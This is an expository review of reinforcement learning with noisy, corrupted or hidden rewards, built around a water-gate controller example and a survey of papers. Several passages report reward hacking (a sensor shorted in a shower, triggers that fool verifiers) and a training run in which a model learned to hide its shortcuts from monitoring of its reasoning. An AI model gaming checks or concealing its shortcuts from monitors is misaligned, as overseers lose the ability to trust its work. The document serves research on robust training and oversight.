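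A controller that reads the same lamp twice needs the distribution of f, the probability that the lamp shows green when the water is contaminated, and not just its average. Suppose f is 0.1 with probability 0.9 and 0.9 with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.18. If f were known to be 0.18, the lamp would show green twice for 0.18² = 3.2% of contaminated water. With f uncertain, the figure is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 9%, because a bad lamp is usually wrong both times. A controller that used only the average would therefore treat a second green light as much stronger evidence of clean water than it is.

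### Why more readings may not reveal the fault

With a sound lamp, the controller expects to see green 78% of the time. If the lamp has failed, it sees green 86% of the time, and over a few thousand readings it can be almost certain that something has changed. It can't tell what. If π is the share of clean water, the frequency of green is

0.95π + f(1 − π)

This is one equation with two unknowns. A frequency of 86% fits a failed lamp (π = 0.8, f = 0.5) and a working lamp with cleaner water (π = 0.894, f = 0.1) equally well. Releasing on green is worth −2.4 in the first case and 7.4 in the second.

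A controller that learns its prior from experience but treats the sensor model as fixed will settle on the second explanation. The lamp's failure therefore leads it to raise its probability of clean water after a green light from 0.974 to 0.988, when the true probability is 0.884.

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) proves a general limit of this kind. The proof uses two worlds that produce the same readings whatever the agent does but have opposite outcomes, so that success in one is failure in the other. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so if an agent never checks an outcome, its expected results in the two worlds add up to at most 1, and in one of them it gets at most one half. If the best possible policy gets V in either world, the agent falls short by at least V − ½, with a probability of at least one half, in one of them. More data from the same sensors doesn't help.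 The result applies only where the agent has to allow for such a pair of worlds. If an engineer already knows that green is more common with clean water, that knowledge rules out the reversed case.

### What can reveal the fault

The most direct evidence about whether the lamp works comes from testing it on water whose condition is known. Suppose an engineer tests the lamp on ten samples of contaminated water and it shows green for five. Each green is 5 times as likely if the lamp has failed as if it works (0.5/0.1), and each red is 0.56 times as likely (0.5/0.9). Together, the ten results are about 165 times as likely if the lamp has failed as if it works.

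The town could instead test the water the gate has released. 2.6% of releases are contaminated if the lamp is sound, and 11.6% if it has failed. These tests can't separate the lamp's error rate from the prior, because nobody tests the water that stayed behind the gate. But they do measure how often water is clean after green, and the controller's decision after green depends only on that frequency.

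Additional sensors can help even if nobody ever learns the true outcome. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several observers who had recorded the same facts about the same patients. The method first estimates the true answer in each case, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable. It then re-estimates each observer's error rates by comparing their answers with the estimated true ones, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

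Counting shows how many sensors the gate needs. Each two-colour sensor has two unknown rates, its frequency of green with clean water and with contaminated water, and the prior is one more unknown. Two sensors have 5 unknowns, but the frequencies of their four colour combinations supply only 3 independent numbers. Three sensors have 7 unknowns, and their eight combinations supply 7 numbers. The controller can then solve for everything, provided that the errors are independent in each state of the water and that it knows the sensors are better than chance. (Otherwise it could swap the labels "clean" and "contaminated" throughout.)

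The information is in how often the sensors agree. For two sensors A and B, let J be the difference between a sensor's two rates of green, a quantity known as Youden's index. It is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 for the sound lamp and 0.45 for the failed one. If the errors are independent, then

P(both green) − P(A green) × P(B green) = π(1 − π) × J of A × J of B

We call the left side the excess agreement of A and B. With a third sensor C, the controller can multiply the excess agreement of A and B by that of A and C, then divide by that of B and C. The J values of B and C cancel, leaving π(1 − π) times the square of A's J. For the lamp, this comes to 0.032 if it has failed and 0.068 if the water has become cleaner, so the controller can now tell the two explanations apart.

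This method depends on the sensors making errors independently. Three lamps wired to one faulty detector always agree, so the method would rate all three as perfect and estimate that 86% of the water is clean. Sensors that seem separate can also share causes of error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers used to train language models, reports that nine leading models acting as judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

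### Two ways to correct for known errors

Suppose the engineer has measured the lamp's error rates correctly. The controller needs a number for each reading, where clean water counts as 1 and contaminated water as 0. There are two good candidates, which adjust the raw reading in opposite directions.

The first is the posterior probability, which the controller has used all along to weight its readings. A green reading counts as 0.974 and a red one as 0.182. Each figure lies between the raw reading and the prior of 0.8, because an unreliable reading should move the controller's estimate only part of the way from the prior toward the reading.

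The second comes from Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, who study agents that learn from rewards that are sometimes flipped. They look for a pair of scores whose average, over the sensor's random errors, equals the truth in each state. If g is the score for green and r the score for red, the two conditions are

0.95g + 0.05r = 1 (clean water)

0.10g + 0.90r = 0 (contaminated water)

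The second condition gives r = −g/9. Substituting this into the first gives

g = 0.90 / 0.85 = 1.059

r = −0.10 / 0.85 = −0.118

The 0.85 is again Youden's index. These scores must lie outside the range from 0 to 1 because errors lower the average reading for clean water to below 1 and raise the average for contaminated water to above 0, and only more extreme scores can offset this.

The posterior averages over the states of the water that might have produced a given reading, whereas the correction averages over the readings that a given state might produce. A single decision needs the posterior, because the controller has one reading and must infer the state of the water from it. The corrected score is useless for this because it ignores the prior. If only 20% of the river's water were clean, a green lamp would raise the probability that the water is clean to 0.70 and a release would score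 −22.6, but the corrected score for green would still be 1.059.

Training is different, because an agent compares methods by their average results over many attempts, and how often it succeeds changes as its behaviour changes. Suppose it is learning to purify water. Method A produces clean water 80% of the time and method B 50%. The table shows each method's average score after many lamp readings.

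| Score used | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Posterior, with a prior of 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Corrected score | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Raw reading (green 1, red 0) | 0.78 | 0.525 | 0.255 |

If method A also cost 0.25 more per load, on the same scale, an agent using the posterior scores would choose B, even though A is worth the extra cost. The posterior scores would have the right average for B if the agent used B's own prior of 0.5, but the agent is still trying to learn that figure, whereas the corrected score needs no prior.

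Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, still converges to the best policy when it uses corrected rewards. In their experiments on five Atari games, the correction raised the average score of another common training method by 84.6% when 10% of rewards were wrong and by 80.8% when 30% were. In some cases the agents did better than with true rewards, and Wang and colleagues guess that the noise encouraged exploration.

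Correcting the score increases its variance. With 80% clean water, the variance of the corrected score is 0.238, compared with 0.16 for the true outcome, so estimating the average to the same precision takes about 50% more readings. In the general bound, the number of samples grows with 1/J², which is 1.4 for the sound lamp and 4.9 for the failed one. The correction breaks down as J approaches zero, because a sensor that is green equally often in both states gives no information about the state. A designer can reduce the variance by mixing raw and corrected rewards, but this adds some bias.

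The correction also requires the right error rates. If the lamp fails and the controller keeps using the old rates, the corrected average is 0.86 × 1.059 − 0.14 × 0.118 = 0.894, the same false figure for the river that the controller reached earlier. When the rates are unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate them with a procedure like Dawid and Skene's, which pools repeated readings of the same state and action to estimate the true reward. They use it only when a given state and action always earn the same true reward. If the true reward also varied, its variation would look the same as sensor errors in the repeated readings.

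### Noisy verifiers in the training of language models

Developers of language models face this problem on a large scale. To improve a model's mathematics or programming, they have it produce many answers and use an automatic checker called a verifier to give each one a reward of 1 or 0. The verifier may compare the answer with a key, run a program against tests, or use another language model to judge the answer.

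Gupta and Joshi find that these types of checker tend to err in different directions. Checkers that compare answers with a key err mostly by rejecting correct ones, for example by treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different. On one set of mathematics problems, such a checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language-model judge wrongly rejected 16.2% and wrongly accepted 33.6%. J was about 0.90 for the first and 0.50 for the second. Tests of programs tend to err by accepting incorrect ones. On 28.5% of sampled tasks in a well-known software benchmark, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect.

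If errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, the average reward is

P(accept given wrong) + J × (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not)

A common training method rewards each answer according to how far it scores above the average for the same question. Subtracting that average removes the first term, which leaves the true signal multiplied by J. (The method also divides by the spread of the rewards, which adds another factor.) Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does over time. If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, then in their idealised analysis p changes at the rate

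−η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so its sign decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, however slowly. At zero the model drifts, and below zero wrong answers take over. In experiments on writing Python programs, they flipped rewards at various rates and found the predicted change of direction at zero.

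Two papers report that training tolerates a good deal of error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with the prediction that noise mainly affects the speed of learning, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that the later stages of training are robust to erroneous rewards. The survey describes one model that rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards.

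*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Performance fell by up to 11.4% as the share of noisy data rose, and a model trained only on noisy data did worse than one rewarded just for formatting its answers correctly.

Gupta and Joshi attribute most of this disagreement to the kind of error. Random errors mainly slow learning, but real training stops after a fixed budget, so slower learning can mean a worse final model. Another model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, even though J was still 0.4. At the same J, wrongly accepted answers did more damage than wrongly rejected ones.

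Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more harm. In controlled arithmetic tasks that the survey describes, a verifier that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the verifier instead accepted any answer that began with "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because answering correctly still earned more reward. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the model produced it at the start, since training can reinforce only what a model already does sometimes.

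Correcting for average error rates doesn't solve this. Suppose the controller at the gate can cover the lamp with green film, and the designer rewards it with the corrected score. Honest operation scores 0.8 on average, while the film scores 1.059 every time, a gain of 0.259. With raw readings, the gain would have been 0.22. The correction is designed for random errors, so it amplifies both the real signal and any error the controller causes on purpose.

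### Errors that depend on the state

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies errors that differ from one state of the world to another. In its model, each state has a true reward and a corruption function that turns the true reward into the observed one. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In another, a real agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, scoring well but losing every race.

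They first prove that if any corruption is possible, no agent can be sure of doing well. For any environment with true rewards between 0 and 1, they construct a second in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption is adjusted so that the agent observes the same things. The agent can't distinguish the two environments, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards over t steps in the two add up to t. In at least one of them, its regret (the shortfall from an agent that knows the true environment) is therefore at least half the greatest regret that any agent could have. Wang and colleagues avoid this result only because they assume that errors occur randomly at fixed rates.

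In practice, designers know something about their sensors, so Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier. They assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that states with high true rewards are common. Two agents still do almost as badly as possible in the worst case. One maximises the observed reward. The other maximises the expected true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence, which is the design this account has recommended for the gate. With n risky states, both can fall short of the best policy by 1 − 1/n per step on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.9 with ten states.

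The second agent fails because, once it has visited every state, it has no more evidence to gather. It settles on the state that looks best given its prior. But in another environment with the same observed rewards, that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward, while a state that looks poor has the highest. Two corrupt states are enough to construct such a case. This is a worst-case result. The agent still makes the best choice on average according to its prior, so if the prior is accurate, it will seldom meet such an environment. But a world-based utility function doesn't supply the missing data, so an agent can be just as wrong with one as without it.

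In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts the inflated reading in the shower. Their main remedy is "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while in another, for instance by watching a person act, reading stories about what people value, or receiving an occasional careful human evaluation. If at most q states corrupt the agent's information, it can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case it takes a majority vote, in which the corrupt sources are always outnumbered. Its average regret then falls towards zero.

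If at most one of a river's monitoring stations is faulty, three stations reporting on the same stretch of water would be enough to determine its true condition. The result assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. This assumption fits a station with a broken sensor, but not a contaminant that every station misses or a person who consistently misjudges certain situations.

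Everitt and colleagues also consider quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among states whose observed reward is high enough, instead of seeking the state with the highest. Suppose 60 states have good true rewards and 3 corrupt states have false maximum readings. A maximiser goes to a corrupt state, while a random choice among the 63 lands on one less than 5% of the time. The method gives up the very best states in return, and it helps only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

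### When the reading itself becomes a target

A sensor that was accurate when an engineer tested it can become unreliable because an agent is under pressure to change its reading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports an example from Google. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it for signs that a model is taking a shortcut, such as satisfying a test without doing the task. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

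*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more of the company's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, so the drop in mentions didn't reflect better behaviour. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

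In the terms used for the lamp, a mention of a shortcut is a reading and the shortcut is the hidden state. The model mentioned 88.8% of its shortcuts at the start of training and 63.6% at the end. Suppose it takes a shortcut in 10% of tasks and never mentions one that it didn't take. A task without a mention then has a 1.2% chance of containing a shortcut at the start of training and a 3.9% chance at the end. A developer who measured the sensor model before training and never updated it would underestimate the risk by a factor of three, and the falling number of mentions would look like progress.

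Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that this follows from the incentives whenever an imperfect monitor is part of the reward, and that more training can then make a system less safe. A sensor can also deteriorate without being attacked. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. They point out that nearly all published error rates come from fixed collections of answers, while a verifier in use checks answers from a model that keeps changing.

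A designer who can check some outcomes does not have to keep the sensor model perfectly up to date. Wang trained a language model on arithmetic with an exploitable reward model, and the language model's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.32. When the training process also checked a random 5% of the responses and used those checks to correct the reward, accuracy reached 0.98, as high as when it checked every response.

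The standard form of this correction works as follows. An unchecked response gets the predicted reward m. A response that the process checks with probability 0.05, and whose true outcome is Y, gets

m + (Y − m) / 0.05

Suppose a worthless response has a predicted reward of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of being checked. It gets 1 if it isn't checked and 1 + (0 − 1)/0.05 = −19 if it is. The average is 0, its true value, and the average would match the true value however wrong the reward model was. When the predictions are poor, the rewards vary widely, which may slow learning. The checks must also be accurate and unpredictable, because a model that could predict which responses would be checked could answer those honestly and exploit the rest.

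## Can an agent learn to pursue outcomes it seldom or never observes?

The controller at the water gate never sees the water, but it can still choose well because its designer gave it a prior and a sensor model. An agent that has to learn these itself needs some evidence about the outcomes it produces. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent gets this evidence by observing a reward after every action. When the reward is hidden, the agent may learn from occasional tests, or it may be unable to learn at all.

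### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the controller can treat the water with one of two chemicals. One purifies it, which is worth 1, and the other does nothing, which is worth 0. The controller doesn't know which is which, nobody ever tests the water, and nothing else the controller observes depends on its choice. It should always use the chemical that purifies the water, but its records would look the same whichever one that is, even after a century.

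Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* contains an abstract version of this problem, with two actions and two hidden states. No mistake is irreversible, so the agent could change course at any time, but it can't learn because it never finds out when it is wrong.

If the controller considers the two worlds equally likely, its expected utility is 0.5 per round whatever it does. A reference agent that knew the true world would get 1 per round, so the controller's regret is 0.5 per round and never falls.

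Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, the averaging step described earlier, gives each chemical a reward of 0.5. The controller's expected utility is still 0.5, so its choices don't change. But the reference agent, which knows the true world, now gets 0.5 as well, because the new reward reflects the controller's ignorance and is the same for both chemicals. Regret drops to zero, although there is still an even chance that the controller is using the wrong chemical. A designer who wants to know whether an agent can learn has to measure regret with the original reward.

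### Rewards that an experiment can measure

Kosoy traces the problem to a reward that depends on a difference with no observable effects. An example would be Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence made no difference to anything she could ever detect. Donating to save lives in Africa is different, because someone can check on the people there even if Alice never does.

Kosoy's remedy is the definition of states mentioned earlier, by what the agent's experiments could reveal. More exactly, an instrumental state specifies, for every way the agent might act, the probability of each sequence of observations that could follow. An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each of these states, subject to two conditions:

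- The reward of a random mixture of states is the weighted average of their rewards. This is the linearity in probability that the gate's scores also needed.
- If two states would respond almost identically for a long time, their rewards are almost equal. The reward therefore can't depend on something that would come to light only after infinitely many steps.

Kosoy then proves that every such reward has an experiment that measures it. The experiment consists of a rule for acting, which ends with probability 1 in any environment, and a score for each possible result. The average score equals the reward of the state where the experiment began. Conversely, any experiment that ends with probability 1 in any environment and has bounded scores defines an instrumental reward function.

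Checking the gate's lamp is a simple experiment of this kind. The corrected scores from the previous section, 1.059 for green and −0.118 for red, average exactly 1 when the water is clean and 0 when it is contaminated. A single score can be far from the true value, because the theorem guarantees only the average.

The experiment may also destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent called Clippy that wants paperclips inside a closed box. It can pull levers that work machinery in the box, and the sounds give it a rough idea of what is happening. It can also open a shutter to see the metal, but the machinery then moves chaotically and ruins the metal's shape. Clippy has to open the shutter sometimes to learn which levers make paperclips, but it must keep the shutter closed most of the time to have any, so its best behaviour is to make paperclips it can't see.

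A reward can also be hidden from an agent that sees everything in front of it. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort solid gold and solid silver balls by weight. It can tell the metals apart by colour, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs a ball.

Kosoy proves an upper bound on regret for cases like the robot's. The agent picks a hypothesis about the world at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts on it for a while. It then pauses to run the reward experiment, updates its beliefs and picks again. The proof assumes that the agent sees the state (though not what the state is worth), that no mistake is irreversible, and that the experiment's average duration is bounded. When the agent gives the future almost as much weight as the present, the bound depends mainly on how hard the reward is to learn. Kosoy warns, however, that learning how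 the world responds to actions may also add substantial regret in practice.

#### Agents that must sacrifice themselves

The assumption about mistakes rules out some cases where a hidden outcome matters most. Kosoy gives the example of a robot bodyguard that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body. The value of the sacrifice depends on whether the person survives, which the robot will never observe.

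The theory assumes that observations continue forever. A designer could add a special "destroyed" observation that the robot receives at every step after its destruction. But then every future in which the robot is destroyed produces the same observations, so all of these futures count as one instrumental state with one reward. The robot would therefore value being destroyed for a person who escapes as much as being destroyed for a person who is shot anyway.

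Kosoy considers several solutions. The agent could reason as if it would continue as a "ghost" that watches the world but can't affect it, which Kosoy calls a very fragile construct. The designer could instead allow many "destroyed" states with different rewards, which makes self-sacrifice easy to represent but gives up any guarantee that the agent can learn. Or an outside adviser could guide the agent through irreversible choices. Kosoy thinks this would probably restore a guarantee, but leaves the proof to future work.

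### Paying to see the reward

Kosoy's experiments can take any form. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler problem, in which the agent chooses an action in each round and decides whether to see the reward immediately. It gets the reward either way, just as the town's water is clean or contaminated whether or not anyone tests it. The agent tries to maximise its total reward minus a fixed amount c for each reward it sees. One of the paper's examples is a clinical trial, where the rewards are patients' outcomes and doctors need expensive tests to measure them.

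An agent learns more slowly when it must give up some reward for each reward it observes. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the reward lost while telling two similar actions apart. If the actions' average rewards differ by Δ, the agent needs roughly 1/Δ² observations. When observing carries no penalty, the agent loses at most Δ per observation, from taking the worse action, so its total loss is about 1/Δ. When each observation carries a penalty of c, the penalties total about c/Δ², because c stays the same however small Δ is. The agent could instead ignore the difference and lose up to nΔ over n rounds.

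The worst case is the value of Δ at which learning and ignoring lose the same amount of reward. Regret is then proportional to n^(1/2) if the agent can observe without losing reward, and to n^(2/3) if it must give up reward to observe. Over a million rounds, these are 1,000 and 10,000, leaving out constant factors. Theorists call the first kind of problem easy and the second hard. They call a problem hopeless if regret grows in proportion to n, as with the two chemicals.

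Two standard strategies fail when an agent loses c each time it observes a reward. Many learning agents are optimistic, meaning they try any action that might turn out to be the best. But taking an action and observing its reward is always worse by c than taking the same action without observing, so a purely optimistic agent never observes. An agent that observes only when the next observation is worth at least c does little better. One more observation rarely changes which action looks best, so its value often seems to be zero. At the gate after the flood, one lamp reading was likewise worth nothing, but two were worth 4.0.

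The best plan is to observe for a while and then stop for good. If observing isn't worth the cost now, it won't be worth it in the next round, when the agent knows no more and has less time left to use what it learns. To decide when to stop, Krueger and colleagues estimate how many observations in a row it would take to change the agent's choice. The agent keeps observing while the cost of that many observations is less than an adjustable multiple of the loss it expects from committing now. In their simulations, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more robust than the others to changes in the cost.

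An agent that is penalized for each observation also has to decide which rewards to observe. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a reward for reaching that position can't affect any choice, and the agent shouldn't observe it. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) illustrates this with two mazes whose layout the agent already knows. If the paths divide only at the end, the agent should observe rewards only at the fork. If they divide at the start, every reward along the way affects which path is better, so the agent should observe rewards everywhere.

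In some tasks the reward function is known but slow to calculate, for example when a chemist has to run a long simulation to evaluate a molecule. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a neural network to predict the reward and reserves the real evaluations for making its predictions accurate for the states the agent visits.

#### Agents that need rewards after training

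The plan to observe rewards and then stop assumes that a trained agent no longer needs to see them. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) describes an exception. Suppose an agent serves two towns, and its utility is the amount of water that the worse-off town gets. Its first action delivers 4 units to one town, chosen at random, and its second action can deliver 4 units to either town. If the agent can see which town got the first delivery, it sends the second to the other town and scores 4. If it can't, it guesses right half the time and averages 2.

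A model that predicts the average reward doesn't help, because it predicts that the first delivery will bring 2 units to each town, which never happens. When rewards are hidden, a different plan may be better. If another route reliably brings 3 units to each town, the agent should take it and score 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend that if rewards will be unavailable after deployment, the designer should train the agent under the same restriction.

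### When a monitor hides the reward

A fixed penalty for observing a reward is too simple a model for many real tasks. An inspector may work only during the day, a sensor may cover only part of a building, and an agent may have to fetch a testing kit before it can see any result. In a monitored Markov decision process, the agent interacts with an environment, which produces rewards, and a connected monitor, which shows the agent either the true reward or nothing. The monitor has its own states, actions and penalties. The agent's goal includes the rewards it doesn't see, so its task stays the same when a supervisor goes home.

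Here the agent sees the state, and only the reward may be missing, whereas the state was hidden in the partially observable process used for the gate.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example of how optimism fails. An agent stands in a corridor with a small coin nearby on the left and a large coin further away on the right. It can see what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent begins with the same high estimate for both coins. It collects the left coin because it is closer, but sees no reward, so it doesn't revise its estimate and keeps collecting the same coin indefinitely. The best long-run behaviour is to collect the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent can discover this only if it has pressed the button at least a few times.

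Parisi and colleagues separate exploring from pursuing rewards. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and the least-tried combination becomes its goal. It heads for this goal whenever the logarithm of the time elapsed, divided by the goal's count, is above a fixed threshold. Since logarithms grow slowly, the agent explores less and less often but never stops. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent eventually learns the best policy if it can reach every state and every reward is visible under some circumstances.

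#### Rewards that never appear

If the second condition fails, no amount of exploration is enough. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem solvable if the agent can eventually see every reward and unsolvable if even one reward stays hidden forever. Under a more exact definition, a problem is solvable if some policy is best for every reward function that fits everything the agent could ever see. A permanently hidden reward then doesn't make the problem unsolvable if every policy collects it anyway. In a hopeless problem, such as one where no reward is ever visible, any policy could be the best.

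For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues use a minimax rule. The agent assumes that every reward it can never see has the lowest possible value, and chooses the best policy on that assumption. In their example, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The minimax agent therefore goes up, even if the treasure is on the left.

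An agent can't apply this rule from the start, because at first it has seen no rewards at all, and pessimism would discourage it from looking. Their algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode:

- In an "optimise" episode, the agent gives the lowest possible value to every reward it has never seen. For everything else it uses its current estimates plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks with the square root of the number of observations.
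- In an "observe" episode, it ignores the task and tries to see rewards it has not yet seen. It prefers actions that might still reveal one.

The agent judges whether an action might still reveal a reward by using an upper limit on the probability that it will. After n failed attempts, the limit is 1 − e^(−β/n), where β sets the confidence level. If β is 3 (about 95% confidence), the limit is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100. The agent therefore gradually gives up on rewards that never appear, and in practice the share of "observe" episodes also falls over time.

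Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is more than slightly worse than the minimax policy for only a limited number of steps. This limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest nonzero probability that the monitor reveals a reward, so it is twenty times higher for a monitor that works 5% of the time than for one that always works. They also show that no algorithm could improve much on this dependence on ρ.

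In experiments, the algorithm did better than the one Parisi and colleagues had proposed on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about equally well on the other five. In a harder grid world, some squares had rewards that the agent could never see, and a button switched the monitor on, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. The new algorithm learned to avoid those squares and reach the treasure, even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time. The older algorithm kept visiting those squares. When the researchers told the agent in advance how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps on average.

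However, the grid world favours pessimism, because its hidden squares carried the worst reward, −10, and so the minimax assumption was correct. Kazemipour and colleagues also note that the older algorithm would eventually learn the minimax policy if its initial estimates were pessimistic.

#### What pessimism gives up

Suppose the gate could also supply a second town, where nobody will ever test the water. If the prior and the lamp's error rates hold there too, releasing water on green is worth 5.6 points per decision. The minimax rule doesn't use the prior or the error rates. It assigns −100 to every release to the second town, so an agent following it never sends water there.

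The rule considers which outcomes are possible but ignores their probabilities, so it would make the same choice if the water were clean 99.9% of the time. This protects the agent against errors in the prior or the sensor model. That may be useful when a designer has no idea what an unseen outcome is like, but it leaves out whatever the designer does know. The agent also needs to know the lowest possible reward and to encounter every state often enough to count its visits.

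### From small tables to similar situations

Most real tasks have far too many states to count. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) trained a simulated robot to water plants in a room with 100 squares. Even this small room has more than 10^18 possible states. They trained one neural network to predict rewards, using the cases where the robot could see them, and another to choose actions based on those predictions.

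In the first test, the robot could ask for monitoring, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. With the reward model, it learned to water the plants and soon stopped asking. A robot that counted every unseen reward as 0 learned to ask all the time. A robot that learned only from visible rewards kept asking whenever it watered a plant.

They then monitored only the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, since the robot's observations can't rule out that watering plants on the right is bad. A strict minimax agent would therefore have let those plants dry out. But the robot watered plants on both sides about equally well, because its network treated similar plants alike.

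The same tendency caused harm when the unmonitored half contained cacti. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, but the robot never observed this penalty and watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. It could see that cacti looked different, but it had no evidence that watering them was penalized.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling reduced this problem with a milder form of pessimism. They trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' predictions tended to be similar for familiar plants and to differ for new ones. The agent repeatedly drew 10 of the models and improved its policy on the 5 that gave it the lowest reward or, in a second version, on only the lowest one. The ordinary robot had watered one kind of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode, and both cautious versions watered it only a fifth as often. Both also watered the familiar plants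 somewhat more than the ordinary robot had, including those in the unmonitored half.

The robot is cautious in this way only when its models disagree. If all 500 had learned that anything green needs water, the robot would have confidently watered a green cactus. The similarity between the two halves of the room is an assumption, like the gate's sensor model, and the robot can't test it without seeing some rewards in the right half.

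### Buying audits and verified outcomes

An agent can sometimes spend resources to observe the outcome or some of the facts that determine it. Wang studies an agent with three sources of evidence. The first is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome. It takes no resources to observe but may be misleading. The second is an audit, which uses resources to reveal one hidden fact behind the outcome. The third is a verification, which uses resources after the task is over to reveal whether the task succeeded. For instance, a software agent might use its own judgment of its patch as the proxy, small tests as audits, and a full acceptance test as verification.

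The earlier proof about pairs of worlds with the same readings and opposite outcomes still applies if the agent requests every available audit and gets the same replies in both worlds. The agent then has to verify some outcomes, unless the designer already knows how the audited facts determine success. In the two-chemical example, an agent that verified none could lose half of what it could have achieved. In Wang's experiments, an agent that requested audits but no verifications scored no better than chance on any task.

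#### Why audits can be much cheaper

Audits can greatly reduce how much verification an agent needs, although they can't replace it entirely. In Wang's main test, the agent chooses between two actions, and k hidden events determine which one is right. Each event is either + or −, and changing any one event reverses the right choice. Early in the task, the agent sees a row of + and − reports. Each event has one report that serves as its cue, and the other reports are irrelevant. The agent has to learn which reports are cues.

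Suppose there are four events and each cue matches its event 80% of the time. The correlation between cue and event is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Auditing an event reveals this correlation directly. A verified outcome depends on all four events, so it is uncorrelated with any one, two or three of the cues. It is correlated only with the product of all four, at 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. The number of cases needed to detect a correlation is inversely proportional to its square, so learning from outcomes takes about 21 times as many cases as learning from audits.

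The gap was larger in simulations with 32 reports, because an agent that learns from outcomes also has to search through many combinations of reports. That agent needed a median of 21,176 episodes, compared with 598 for an agent that audited every event. The auditing agent needed only one verification, to find out which of the two actions goes with which combination of events. At Wang's prices, the agent that learned from outcomes paid 21,388 and the auditing agent paid 246, a ratio of 87.

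This ratio depends on the prices and the cues. Wang charges 1 for a verification, 0.1 for an audit and 0.01 for an episode. If an audit cost as much as a verification, the ratio would be about 9, and audits would lose their advantage at about 9 times the price of a verification. With cues that match 90% of the time, the ratio at the original prices is about 14. With a single hidden event, both agents need about the same number of episodes, so the whole difference comes from the price.

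The benefit of learning the cues is also small in the four-event case. An agent that has learned all four cues, but can't buy audits when it acts, makes the right choice only 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang notes that if a designer accepts a fixed level of accuracy, the advantage of audits disappears as the number of events grows, because even guessing is soon close enough to the best possible result.

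#### Tests with neural networks

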